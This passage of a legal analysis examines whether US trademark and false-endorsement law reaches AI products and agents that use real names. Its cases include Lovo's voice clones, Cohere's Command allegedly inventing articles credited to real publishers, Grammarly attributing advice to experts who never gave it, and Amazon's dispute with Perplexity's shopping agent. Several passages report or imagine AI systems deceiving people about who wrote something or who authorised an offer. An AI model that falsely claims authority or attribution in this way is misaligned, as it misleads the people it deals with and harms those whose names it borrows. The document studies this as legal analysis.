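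The actors also had a claim under New York's consumer protection statutes. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in the voices. If the clones broke the Civil Rights Law, subscribers who used them could be liable too, and would have received less than they paid for. The models' claim under one of these statutes had failed because the misuse of their pictures was a private dispute, whereas Lovo had sold its clones to the public. The actors also kept their contract claims, and Sage kept a copyright claim over Lovo's use of the original recording in its marketing. Oetken dismissed the fraud claims and most of the remaining claims. He let the actors rewrite their claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its software on their recordings. He didn't let them rewrite the Lanham Act claims, because the main problem was legal and more facts were unlikely to fix it.

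Tushnet doubts that the Civil Rights Law will fully compensate the actors. She reads the statute as essentially covering uses in advertising, and asks how much of their loss came from Lovo's advertisements and how much from the product itself.

Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) concerned only the actors' rewritten training claim, and the court had scheduled a hearing for June 16, 2026. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells off a company's assets. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the judge paused the case on May 28 and that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. An appeals court may therefore never review the Lanham Act ruling, which other judges can find persuasive but don't have to follow.

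### Articles the publishers never wrote

Cohere sells AI language models called Command, which it promotes partly as a way to keep up with the news. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic*, the *Guardian*, *Forbes* and *Politico*, sued it in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Most of the case concerns copyright, but the publishers also bring trademark claims. They allege that when a user asks for a particular article while Command's access to outside sources is switched off, Command often generates an entirely made-up text and presents it under the real publication's name.

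In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, issued in November 2025, Judge McMahon (2025) allowed the publishers suing Cohere to proceed with their claims under section 43(a)(1)(A) and for infringement of their registered trademarks. Her answers to Cohere's defenses matter beyond the news business because deployers of AI agents would probably raise similar ones.

Cohere denied using the publishers' names in commerce. It argued that customers pay for access to the model, not for any particular answer, and that only the person who asked the question sees the answer. McMahon asked whether consumers had seen the trademarks in connection with a commercial transaction. The publishers alleged that users saw them in Cohere's free online trial, which Cohere offers to attract paying customers. McMahon also accepted that people who trusted an invented article might not visit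 the publisher's site or buy a subscription. The publishers' examples came from their own investigators, but they were enough at this stage.

Cohere also objected that the publishers had not identified any confused readers. McMahon held that their complaint did not have to do so, or work through the confusion factors, because Command had used marks indistinguishable from theirs. She found confusion especially plausible because the publishers had publicly announced licensing deals with other AI companies. A user who knows about those deals has good reason to think an article in an AI product is genuine.

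Cohere's remaining defense was nominative fair use. It said it used the publishers' names only to identify the articles that users had requested. Nominative fair use allows a dealer to describe a secondhand Chanel handbag as Chanel, but McMahon wrote that it does not let a defendant falsely attribute its own goods to the trademark's owner. She agreed with the publishers that, on Cohere's reasoning, anyone could put Chanel's name on a handbag that Chanel had never made.

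She did not finally reject the defense, however. In the heading for this part of the opinion, she writes that the doctrine "does not apply", but in the text she says only that she is doubtful, and she declines to decide the merits on a motion to dismiss. *Cited and Indicted* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Thompson Coburn, reports only the firmer statement. The firm also suggests that this may be the first decision to hold that material an AI invents and falsely attributes to someone can lead to liability under the Lanham Act. Cohere will be liable only if the publishers prove their allegations.

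McMahon also had to address *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), in which the Supreme Court stopped plaintiffs from using the Lanham Act as a substitute for copyright. Cohere cited it to argue that trademark law should not apply to products made of words. McMahon read *Dastar* as covering only defendants who present someone else's content as their own. Cohere had allegedly presented its own text as someone else's, which she called "a classic passing-off claim". In American usage, passing off means selling one's own goods under another's name. An agent that writes its own offer and presents it as the novelist's does the same thing.

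The case is still under way. In June a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on the use of AI in their newsrooms (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*). Motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide claims without a trial, are due on December 18, 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*). By then the publishers will need evidence to support their allegations of confusion.

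### Advice from experts who never gave it

Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by Superhuman Platform, launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025 for customers who paid $12 a month. According to *Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026), a customer who submitted a draft was told that the software was "finding experts to review your piece". The next message might read "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", followed by a summary of the investigative journalist's career. Comments under Angwin's name, such as "Lead with personal stake", then appeared beside passages of the draft. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert. Others presented this way included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the journalist Kara Swisher.

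Angwin had not agreed to this. She learned of it from a March 9, 2026, article by the journalist Casey Newton, another expert included without consent, and sued two days later.

"Finding experts to review your piece" suggests that the experts will take part, while "inspired" suggests only that the software drew on their published work. Customers had to click on a comment to see the word "inspired". Particle's *Grammarly CEO Defends Scrapped 'Expert Review' as Attribution, Not Impersonation* reports that check marks appeared next to the experts' names. Many websites use check marks to show that they have verified an account, so some customers may have taken the marks as a sign that the experts were involved.

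*Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (TheHuman2AI, 2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, quotes the company as saying that it mentioned the experts "for educational purposes only". Like the small print in the Woody Allen advertisement, this does not make clear to customers whether the experts had agreed. A disclaimer such as "Angwin did not write or approve this advice" would have been clear, but it would also have made the feature harder to sell.

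Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized for the rollout and withdrew the feature, which he said had not been popular. According to Particle, he called the lawsuit's claims baseless because Expert Review only credited its sources. That is close to a nominative fair use argument, and it is stronger than Cohere's because Cohere's invented articles carried a plainly false attribution, while Grammarly's suggestions may have drawn on Angwin's work. But a source should be credited only for what she wrote, and Angwin says Grammarly put her name on advice she never gave and might disagree with.

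She nevertheless makes no claim under the Lanham Act. She relies on California's statutory and judge-made rights of publicity and on New York's Civil Rights Law, with unjust enrichment as a fallback. This is a little surprising, because she alleges that Superhuman wanted customers to think the experts were giving the advice or were at least associated with it, and section 43(a)(1)(A) covers those beliefs.

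Angwin's complaint does not explain why she chose publicity law, but in an article quoted by Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, she says there is "an old law that's able to do the job" and that at least 25 states have similar publicity statutes. Under publicity law, she does not have to prove confusion. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026), a lawyer's analysis, describes the central question in such cases as whether the company used someone's identity, which Superhuman has little basis to dispute.

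The form of the lawsuit probably matters as well. Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Superhuman used without consent, at least hundreds of people. In a class action of this kind, the questions that members share must outweigh their individual questions. Whether Superhuman obtained written consent is much the same question for everyone, but whether customers recognized an expert and believed that the expert had taken part would have different answers for Stephen King and a little-known editor. The models in *Electra* differed in recognition, and a Lanham Act claim could have split Angwin's group in the same way.

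Most uses of the names took place inside the software, after the customer had paid, so they may fall outside New York's publicity statute if Tushnet is right that it is essentially about advertising. Angwin answers that Superhuman used the names to sell subscriptions. California's statute suits her better because it covers the use of a name "on or in products", although the use must be knowing. She argues that California law can apply to people across the country because Superhuman has its headquarters there and, she says, built the feature there.

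Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York. He does not appear to have ruled on these arguments yet.

### Which case is closest to "I act for X"?

The comparison is clearest in the novelist example, where the agent makes its claim openly.

| | Allen | Lovo | Cohere | Agent in the novelist example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant used | A look-alike's face | Cloned voices under invented names | The publishers' own marks | The novelist's real name |
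| What the audience learned from it | That Allen was apparently involved | Nothing about the actors | Who had apparently written the article | Who has apparently authorized the offer |
| Who saw or heard it | The public | Subscribers and their audiences | Users who had asked for an article | Publishers who had asked for nothing |
| Result under section 43(a)(1)(A) | Injunction | Claim dismissed | Claim continues | No ruling |

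Lovo is the most distant of the three cases. In the agent's email to a publisher, the novelist's name identifies who stands behind the offer, as a mark ordinarily does. The publisher is not buying the name itself, so the reason for dismissing the voice actors' claim does not apply. The actors' position would also be stronger if someone used the Kyle Snow clone to telephone an advertising agency and said "This is Paul Lehrman", because the voice would then identify Lehrman and the agency would believe it was dealing with him.

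The novelist's complaint is most like Allen's, because both object that other people will think they agreed to take part in something. The novelist's facts are stronger, because Allen's audience had to infer his involvement from a look-alike's face, while the agent states the novelist's involvement in words. The look-alike appeared in a public advertisement and the agent writes privately to a few publishers, but this should not matter much, because Section 43(a) limits false advertising claims, but not false endorsement claims, to "commercial advertising or promotion".

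A deployer would probably argue that the agent composed each message afresh for a single reader, or that it used the name only to identify the writer it was discussing. In *Cohere*, McMahon did not accept similar arguments at the first stage of the case. She relied, however, on Cohere's efforts to win customers for its own product, and publishers who hear from the agent are not the deployer's customers in that sense. The agent is offering them a book deal, which is at least as commercial as a free trial, but a court would have to extend her reasoning to cover such an offer.

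The shop would get less help from *Cohere*. The agent sells the shop's real goods, so it names the shop accurately, as a dealer in secondhand Chanel does. McMahon quoted the Second Circuit's condition that a trader must not imply an affiliation with the brand's owner. The shop would therefore have to point to something beyond the use of its name, such as a copied logo, an order confirmation that appears to come from the shop, or a reply in which the agent writes "our store".

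The charity example looks more like *Cohere*, since in both cases software writes a text and puts a real organization's name on it. But the charity example lacks the commercial transaction that McMahon found in Cohere's free trial. The citizen whose name an agent signs to a public comment is in an even weaker position. Oetken accepted that a completely anonymous face cannot support a false endorsement claim, and New York's Civil Rights Law protects unknown people only against uses in advertising and trade.

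## Does the law reach a business that falsely appears to be someone's agent?

No court has ruled on an AI agent that claims to act for someone, but judges have often dealt with similar businesses. Car brokers, ticket sites and food delivery apps sell what other companies make, and they can't describe their work without naming those companies. Trademark law lets them use the names but prohibits them from leading customers to think the company has authorized the arrangement. American Airlines had trouble proving this kind of deception when it accused a ticket site of posing as its agent.

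### What an independent broker may say

Farzad and Lisa Tabari were car brokers who collected offers from Lexus dealers for their customers. They advertised on buy-a-lexus.com and buyorleaselexus.com. Toyota, which owns the Lexus brand, sued them, and a trial judge barred them from using "Lexus" in any domain name. The Ninth Circuit set that order aside in *Toyota v. Tabari* (2010), a leading decision on nominative fair use.

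Under *Tabari*, a court asks whether people could readily identify the product without the mark, whether the defendant used more of the mark than necessary, and whether the defendant falsely suggested that the mark's owner sponsored or endorsed the business. The Tabaris specialized in Lexus cars and needed the word "Lexus" to say so. The court thought an address like buy-a-lexus.com described what people could buy there, whereas an address containing "official" would suggest a connection with the brand. The court also put the burden of proving confusion on Toyota.

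The court took a different view of the stylized Lexus emblem and Toyota's own photographs of the cars, which had appeared on an earlier version of the Tabaris' site. It thought these images were more than the brokers needed and might make some customers think they were dealing with a Toyota affiliate, since anyone can cheaply copy the look of a luxury brand online. The Tabaris had since removed the images and added a prominent notice that they were not an authorized Lexus dealer.

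Courts elsewhere use the doctrine differently. The Ninth Circuit asks the three questions instead of applying its usual confusion factors. In a 2016 case about a computer security certification, the Second Circuit told judges to consider similar questions along with the usual factors. An outright false claim of authorization would count against the defendant under either approach.

### The ticket site

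Skiplagged is a New York company that sells airline tickets online. According to Skift's *Skiplagged Ordered to Pay $9.4 Million to American Airlines*, about 30 percent of the flights booked there are for "hidden-city" travel, in which the traveler buys a ticket with a connection in the city they want to reach and skips the last flight. In October 2024, Skift (2024) found the site offering a $162 trip from Washington to Philadelphia, on an itinerary that continued to Boston. American's cheapest fare for the same flight to Philadelphia was $491. Airlines forbid the practice, and American can cancel the tickets.

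American Airlines sued Skiplagged in August 2023. Its *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Skiplagged pretended to be American's authorized agent when dealing with travelers and a traveler when dealing with American.

Several small signs were evidence of the first pretense. Skiplagged put the words "American Airlines" and the airline's eagle logo, the "flight symbol", beside its search results. One page sent customers to American's website through links described as "provided by our partners", although American had no partnership with the site. After a sale, Skiplagged emailed the customer American's itinerary and booking code, as an authorized agent would. American alleged that customers blamed it when something went wrong, and that it lost more money trying to help them.

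The second pretense came during the purchase, when Skiplagged entered the customer's name and card details on American's website. The site's terms forbid commercial use and allow a user to act as an agent only for members of the user's household or a direct supervisor at work.

Judge Mark Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas decided several of the claims before trial in his *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2024). He agreed that Skiplagged booked tickets "disguised as the underlying consumer", but rejected the contract claim because American had known about the site since at least 2016 and missed Texas's four-year deadline to sue. American argued that each booking was a new breach. Pittman answered that every visit to the website formed a new contract, so no single contract was breached repeatedly. This reasoning is slightly odd, because a new contract would seem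 to give each new breach its own deadline.

American did better on copyright. It had registered the flight symbol as an artistic work, and Skiplagged had used an identical image as late as August 2023. Skiplagged argued fair use under copyright law, which is separate from nominative fair use. Pittman rejected that defense, noting American's point that only an authorized agent can make contracts of carriage on the airline's behalf.

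He left the trademark claim to the jury because the parties disputed whether American had an excuse for its delay and whether Skiplagged had deliberately exploited the airline's name. His order therefore doesn't decide whether the site looked authorized.

### Why the jury sided with Skiplagged on the name

According to *Jury Deliberating in AA's Trademark Suit Against Skiplagged* (Tomaso, 2024), American Airlines' lawyer Paul Yetter argued at trial that nobody would buy a ticket from a website they believed had no authority to sell it. Skiplagged's lawyer, William Kirkman, answered that the site used American's marks only to show which flights were American's. He also pointed to the site's promotional line, "We show you flights the airlines don't want you to see," and to a warning that airlines dislike customers who skip flights to save money.

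On October 15, 2024, the jury found that Skiplagged's use of the marks was nominative fair use, and American received nothing for the trademark claim, which Kirkman told The Texas Lawbook had "dominated the trial". The jury awarded American $9.4 million for copyright infringement. Half of this came from Skiplagged's revenues, according to Courthouse News' *Jury awards American Airlines $9.4 million from website behind 'skiplagging' hack*.

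Juries don't give reasons, but the warnings are the most likely explanation. Plagiarism Today's *Skiplagged, American Airlines and a Bizarre Copyright Verdict* (2024) gives the same explanation. Yetter's argument assumed that customers want an authorized seller, while Skiplagged attracted customers by telling them that airlines disapproved of what it sold. The argument was probably stronger for the roughly 70 percent of bookings that did not use the hidden-city trick, since those customers were buying ordinary tickets and had less reason to think about the airline's attitude.

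The jury apparently accepted Skiplagged's use of the logo as well as the name, even though Pittman had already held that copying the logo infringed copyright. The two results are compatible because only the trademark claim required the jury to consider what customers would believe. Copyright protects the drawing itself, so American could win that claim without showing that anyone had mistaken Skiplagged for its agent. By the time of the trial, Skiplagged had stopped using the logo but still used the airline's name.

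In May 2025 Pittman upheld the finding on the marks and refused to revive the contract claims (Keckley, *Judge Affirms $9.4M Verdict For American Airlines In IP Case*, 2025). The jury had set the copyright award at $23.7 million but found that American could have avoided $14.3 million of its losses. Pittman kept this reduction (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Affirms American Airlines' $9 Million Copyright Verdict*, 2025). American also obtained a permanent injunction and announced an appeal over the use of its name. The Fifth Circuit, which would hear the appeal, does not appear to have ruled.

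One verdict cannot establish a rule that disclaimers protect unauthorized sellers. Another federal jury rejected a similar defense, nominative fair use, from Vintage Brand, which sold clothing and other goods bearing old Penn State logos. According to Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025), the jury did not think the company's disclaimers were enough to prevent confusion about a link with the university. Putting a university's logo on a sweatshirt differs from naming an airline in a list of flights, because the logo is a large part of what the buyer is paying for.

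### Restaurants that never signed up

Food delivery apps come closer to the shop example because their customers usually have no reason to suspect a dispute. Apps such as Grubhub and DoorDash built their businesses on agreements with restaurants, but they also listed restaurants that had not agreed. When a diner ordered from one of these, the app typically sent a driver to buy the meal like any other customer. The diner saw the restaurant's name and a menu that might be out of date. The restaurant often learned of the listing from an unexpected order or a complaint.

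In 2020, two restaurants, one in California and one in North Carolina, brought a proposed class action against Grubhub in Illinois. They claimed that Grubhub's listings falsely suggested a partnership, which is a false association claim under section 43(a)(1)(A). Grubhub settled, so the case produced no final ruling on whether diners were confused. In *Lona's Lil Eats v. DoorDash* (2021), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a Lanham Act suit by a St. Louis restaurant. The restaurant alleged that DoorDash had listed it without permission and wrongly told diners that it was closed or could not deliver to them. Such a false statement can send a customer to a competitor even if the customer never thinks about who authorized the listing.

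The restaurants had a better argument than American that customers would assume an agreement existed. A diner who knows that Grubhub usually works with restaurants by agreement will naturally assume that a listed restaurant has agreed, whereas Skiplagged told customers the opposite in its advertising. Judge McMahon's reasoning about the publishers' licensing deals in *Cohere* was similar to the restaurants' argument.

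Regulators eventually did more than the private suits to change the practice. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Illinois attorney general accused Grubhub of listing as many as 325,000 restaurants without permission and of deceiving diners and drivers in other ways. Grubhub agreed to pay $25 million and to list restaurants only with their consent. Unlike a small restaurant suing on its own, the agencies did not have to show that each restaurant's name was a strong mark or prove what particular diners believed.

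### Why "we hold a license" is usually not false advertising

A business that falsely claims to be authorized may not be liable under section 43(a)(1)(B), the part of the Lanham Act that covers false advertising. That provision prohibits misrepresenting the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods, services or commercial activities, and most courts do not treat a false claim to hold a license as a statement about any of those things.

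The reason goes back to *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let its copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War. Dastar copied and edited the series, then sold the videos as its own production. Fox argued that Dastar had misrepresented the "origin" of the videos. The Supreme Court held that the origin of goods means whoever made the physical products on sale, so Dastar was the origin of its own tapes. Otherwise, Fox could have used trademark law to control a work that had entered the public domain.

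Lower courts have applied the same concern to false advertising. In *Sybersound v. UAV* (2008), a karaoke company complained that its competitors falsely told customers their recordings were fully licensed. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because it would have let a business litigate copyrights that belonged to other people. In *Agence France Presse v. Morel* (2011), Agence France Presse had distributed Daniel Morel's photographs of the Haiti earthquake through Getty Images under another man's name. Morel argued that the companies had falsely presented themselves as entitled to license the pictures. The New York judge applied *Dastar* and dismissed his Lanham Act claims but let his copyright claims proceed, and Morel later won on those.

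This rule keeps nearly every copyright dispute from also becoming a Lanham Act dispute. Almost everyone who sells a photograph or a song implies that they have the right to sell it, and without the rule that implication could count as false advertising.

The rule is harder to defend when the license affects what the buyer receives. For example, a customer who buys a cloned voice for a commercial needs the right to broadcast it, and a traveler needs a ticket the airline will honor. Judges in the same New York court have reached different results. In *Trackman v. GSP Golf* (2024), a dispute between golf simulator companies, the judge allowed a false advertising claim over licensing. Judge Oetken's Lovo ruling lists the decisions on both sides.

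The exact wording of an AI agent's claim therefore matters. "I hold the rights to this novel" is a statement about a license, and a court following *Morel* would probably expect the novelist to sue for copyright infringement. If the agent offers a book that doesn't exist, there may be no copyright to infringe. "I represent this novelist" names the person whose authority the agent claims and misstates its affiliation with that person, which section 43(a)(1)(A) expressly covers. The novelist should therefore base the claim on the use of the name, because the deployer could invoke *Dastar* against a complaint that is mainly about the sale of rights.

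### The shop and "Buy for Me"

In the shop example, *Tabari* is a good starting point for the deployer, because an agent that accurately says something like "I can order this for you from the shop's website" is not claiming any authority.

A copied logo or a phrase such as "our store" would weaken the deployer's position. So would smaller signs, such as an email address or domain name that implies a connection by combining the shop's name with the word "official". If the agent calls the shop a "partner", it makes the same kind of statement that American objected to, without warnings like Skiplagged's to counteract it. A court can consider all these signs together.

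An AI agent also creates a problem of proof that the Tabaris' website did not. Everyone who visited the website on a given day saw the same words, but an AI agent can describe itself accurately to one buyer and as the shop's own assistant to the next. To show how often the agent misdescribed itself, the shop would need records of the conversations, which the deployer will usually hold. A few misleading messages among thousands might persuade a judge that the deployer should correct the agent, but they would be weaker evidence that an appreciable number of buyers were probably misled.

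A small shop also has to show that its name works as a mark. Regular customers may know the name well, but buyers who first hear of it from the agent don't, so the shop should look for evidence of recognition among the people the agent contacted. If the agent copied the shop's product photographs, as Skiplagged copied the flight symbol, the shop may also have a copyright claim, which does not require proof of confusion. But the shop must own the copyright and register it before suing.

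A false endorsement claim would be harder to win against Amazon's "Buy for Me" tool, which orders from other businesses' websites, because its agent openly works for the buyer. Amazon also truthfully presents the items as coming from the brand's own site, so it has a good nominative fair use defense, particularly in the Ninth Circuit.

The shop's best answer, like the restaurants', would be that people know Amazon as a marketplace where businesses choose to sell, so they may assume that a shop listed there has joined. Amazon's size makes that assumption more natural than it would be on a little-known site. When Amazon announced the tool, it also said that the brand would handle delivery, returns and customer service. Skiplagged similarly sent its customers to American for help after a sale. Customers may not take this as a sign of authorization before they buy, but it leaves the shop to deal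 with complaints about an arrangement it did not choose.

A survey could test the assumption by comparing how people react to the real listing and to one that adds "This shop has not agreed to sell through Amazon". The shop would still face Lemley and McKenna's objection, because a buyer who receives the right notebook at the right price may not care whether the shop agreed to the listing.

Errors in the listings may give shops a simpler claim. A listing that offers sold-out goods, as Amazon's listings of Angie Chua's stationery did, misstates their availability, much as DoorDash allegedly misstated a restaurant's opening hours. *Dastar* does not bar this claim because the error is about the goods themselves. The shop would still have to show that the error misled customers about something important to them and hurt the shop's sales or goodwill.

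### The agent that shops as the customer

Amazon has also objected to another company's shopping agent. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon complained that Comet did not disclose when it was shopping on a human's behalf. As with the second pretense in *Skiplagged*, the seller thinks it is dealing with the customer directly.

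Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* identifies Amazon's claims as unauthorized access under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. Amazon did not rely on false endorsement, which fits the facts poorly. Comet's user had asked it to shop, so any implied claim to act for the user was true. Comet did not disclose that it was software, but that did not tell anyone that Amazon approved of Perplexity. Amazon was also the party allegedly deceived, as a seller dealing with a disguised buyer, and *Lexmark* gives a deceived business little help.

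Amazon had a more direct claim under the computer-access statutes. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit let a platform revoke an outside company's access even though users had shared their passwords with the company. If the company kept using the platform after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, its access was unauthorized. Amazon could cite this precedent to argue that its customers' consent was not enough. In March 2026 a district judge in California found that Amazon would probably win and barred Comet's agent from Amazon accounts while the case continued.

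The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the technical details decided the appeal. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for an item, the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. On the evidence before the judges, Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the agent as a tool, and the statute applies only to a person or company that gains access.

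The judges limited this ruling, stating that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, including tort law, and they noted that Amazon could still set terms of service for its users. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in the same post, says this may leave the users exposed. He also thinks courts will look more closely at how much an AI company helps its users, and may at some point treat the company as the one acting.

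The ruling will make it harder for small shops to use hacking law against the companies that make customers' own AI agents. "Buy for Me" may be different, because Amazon's agent probably reaches the shop from Amazon's computers, not the customer's. If Amazon had won on its broad reading of *Power Ventures*, a shop that had told Amazon to stay away could have tried the same argument against Amazon. But most small shops let anyone browse and buy without an account, and in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) the Ninth Circuit indicated that the federal hacking statute probably does not cover pages open to the public.

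Amazon's two positions are more consistent on disclosure than on permission. Its own agent, "Buy for Me", places orders from an address that ends in "buyforme.amazon", so shops can tell where the orders came from, and Amazon complains that Comet gives sellers no such sign. But Amazon wants other companies' agents to get its permission first, while "Buy for Me" includes shops until they opt out.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but Amazon has since filed an amended complaint. It has also blocked Meta's Muse, the agent Joe Thomas used to run his business, from its store. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's accusation that Perplexity told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. That accusation could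 change the outcome if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the judges relied on evidence that Perplexity's servers never reached Amazon directly.

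## Does it matter whether the agent is selling anything?

A false endorsement claim may fail if the agent sells nothing, as in the charity and private person examples, even if its messages deceive the officials who read them. Section 43(a)(1) covers a misleading use of a name only "on or in connection with any goods or services", and federal appeals courts disagree about how much commercial activity those words require.

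The statute also requires a use "in commerce", but that phrase does little to narrow it. Leval (1997) concluded in *United We Stand America v. United We Stand America, New York* that the phrase does not confine the Act to people seeking a profit. He explained that drafters added it to stay within Congress's powers, because in 1879 the Supreme Court had struck down a federal trademark law that was not limited to commerce Congress could regulate.

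### Critics

The narrow reading comes mostly from cases about critics. In 2001 Michael Kremer, unhappy with his hair restoration treatment at Bosley Medical Institute, started a critical website that used the company's name as its address. *Opinion web site does not infringe trademark*, an account of *Bosley v. Kremer* (2005) by the press-freedom group RCFP, quotes the Ninth Circuit's reason for rejecting Bosley's trademark claim: "Kremer is not Bosley's competitor; he is their critic." Kremer used the name to express an opinion about Bosley's services and had none of his own to sell.

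The Fourth Circuit explained the requirement more fully in a dispute between two nonprofits. The Radiance Foundation, a Christian group opposed to abortion, published an article headed "NAACP: National Association for the Abortion of Colored People". The trial judge found that this infringed the NAACP's marks, relying partly on a survey and on phone calls from people angry about the organization's supposed support for abortion. The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in *The Radiance Foundation, Inc. v. NAACP* (Wilkinson, 2015).

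Wilkinson reasoned that a defendant must normally use the name in connection with its own goods or services, not those of the name's owner. Radiance had published information, which is simply speech unless it has some commercial component. Its web pages had a "Donate" button, but the button sat to one side and did not use the NAACP's name. He said the result might differ if the name seemed to identify who would receive the money. The angry callers were at most mistaken about what the NAACP believed, and Wilkinson wrote that "policy stances are neither goods nor services", although an organization may use goods or services to convey them.

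Wilkinson counted at least five other circuits that exempted all noncommercial uses, while the Second Circuit did not. He did not quite adopt the exemption, but he thought the best guide was the constitutional law of commercial speech, which deals with advertising and offers to do business.

### Impostors

The Second Circuit case involved a group that claimed someone else's identity. "United We Stand America" was the slogan of Ross Perot's 1992 presidential campaign. After Perot's New York supporters quarreled, Alex Rodriguez set up a separate organization under nearly the same name. It raised money, endorsed candidates and issued press releases. Rodriguez argued that politics was not a service.

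Leval answered that a political group performs a service when it tells voters which candidates share its aims. Voters could learn nothing from an endorsement if any group could issue one in the name of the Republican or Democratic Party. He also rejected the suggestion in an earlier case that spreading ideas is never a service, because anyone could then open a school and call it Harvard. For Leval, the important difference was between using a name to comment on its owner and using it to identify the speaker.

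The Sixth Circuit took up this question in *Libertarian National Committee, Inc. v. Saliba* (2024). Two factions each claimed to be the Libertarian Party of Michigan. The national party recognized one, and the other kept using the party's name to endorse candidates, advertise events and file campaign finance reports. The court held that these were services and upheld most of an order barring the unrecognized faction from using the name. It let the faction keep using the name in online fundraising appeals that carried a clear disclaimer, because its pop-up notices explained the dispute, identified the recipient of the donation and linked to the other faction's site.

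Gibbons thought the conflict between the circuits was overstated, because the narrow decisions concerned people discussing a name's owner. That is largely right, but some disagreement remains. Wilkinson's statement about policy stances has no exception for impostors. *United We Stand* and *Saliba* also rested on section 32 of the Act, which protects registered marks. Gibbons cites a leading treatise for the view that section 43(a), which an unregistered charity must rely on, does require commercial activity.

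Other recent decisions show that the defendant's line of business doesn't settle whether a false endorsement claim can proceed. In January 2026 the First Circuit allowed such a claim over Puerto Rico's use of the late baseball player Roberto Clemente's name on license plates and a public facility, so a government can be a defendant. But IP Update's *Equity Is Neither a "Good" Nor a "Service" Under Lanham Act* reports a December 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling to that effect, in a case about a Japanese company that had pitched to investors. An agent that used a company's name only to sell shares might therefore escape the Act, even if the sales involved a great deal of money.

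### Testifying and litigating under a borrowed name

An older case from Idaho is closer to the charity example. The Committee for Idaho's High Desert was a small environmental group that campaigned to limit grazing and other uses of public land. In 1993 it tried to join a lawsuit to defend the Bruneau snail's listing as an endangered species. Three men from farming and ranching organizations on the other side discovered that the group had lost its corporate status in 1985 for failing to file a form. Within 24 hours they registered a corporation under its name. Their allies then argued that the real group could not take part in the lawsuit.

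The following January one of the three, Ted Hoffman, said at a US Air Force hearing that he was president of the Committee for Idaho's High Desert and that the group supported a proposed training range. He knew the real group opposed the range. He later admitted using the title to gain credibility as an environmentalist.

The false committee had started with $120 and conducted no actual business, but Boyle (1995) still found infringement after a trial in *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost*. He counted the real group's testimony, comments to agencies and letters to officials among its services, and officials among its "consumers". The Ninth Circuit (1996) upheld that finding and ruled that the three men could also be personally liable. It held that forming the corporation and testifying in its name would be enough to violate section 43(a) "in connection with services".

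*Yost* is unclear about whose services it meant. Hoffman's group engaged in advocacy, so the testimony could count as its own service, which would satisfy Wilkinson's rule. But if advocacy is always a service, Kremer's website was one too, and the Ninth Circuit held otherwise nine years later. The two decisions are consistent only if it matters how the speaker uses the name, as Leval and Gibbons thought.

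Litigants in Texas recently tried a similar trick on a law firm. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Lewis Brisbois Bisgaard & Smith LLP v. Michael Joseph Bitgood* (2026), Bitgood and another tenant were suing a landlord represented by the national firm Lewis Brisbois. Bitgood and his lawyer, Susan Norman, found that the firm's Texas registration had lapsed and registered a new entity under its name. They then persuaded the state court that the real firm had no authority to represent the landlord. After the firm told them to stop, they kept filing court papers under its letterhead. They also printed false business cards.

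Nobody in this scheme was selling legal services to the public. *Two Texas Lawyers May Face Discipline* (Torralva 2024) describes its purpose as stopping the firm from defending its clients. The Fifth Circuit, relying on *Yost*, still upheld the finding of unfair competition under section 43(a) and a permanent injunction. This is the closest any appeals court has come to a case about an agent that falsely claims authority to represent someone. Its weight is limited because the court treated the issue as use "in commerce" without separately analyzing goods or services, and relied partly on the defendants' concessions. The opinion is also unpublished, so later judges need not follow it.

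Damages are still in dispute. The trial judge awarded $1 million against Bitgood and $500,000 against Norman in statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss for counterfeiting a registered mark. But the registration for the firm's full name had lapsed between 2020 and 2022, when the defendants used the name. The Fifth Circuit set the award aside in October 2025 and sent the question back to the trial court, where the firm can still argue that the defendants counterfeited its other registered marks.

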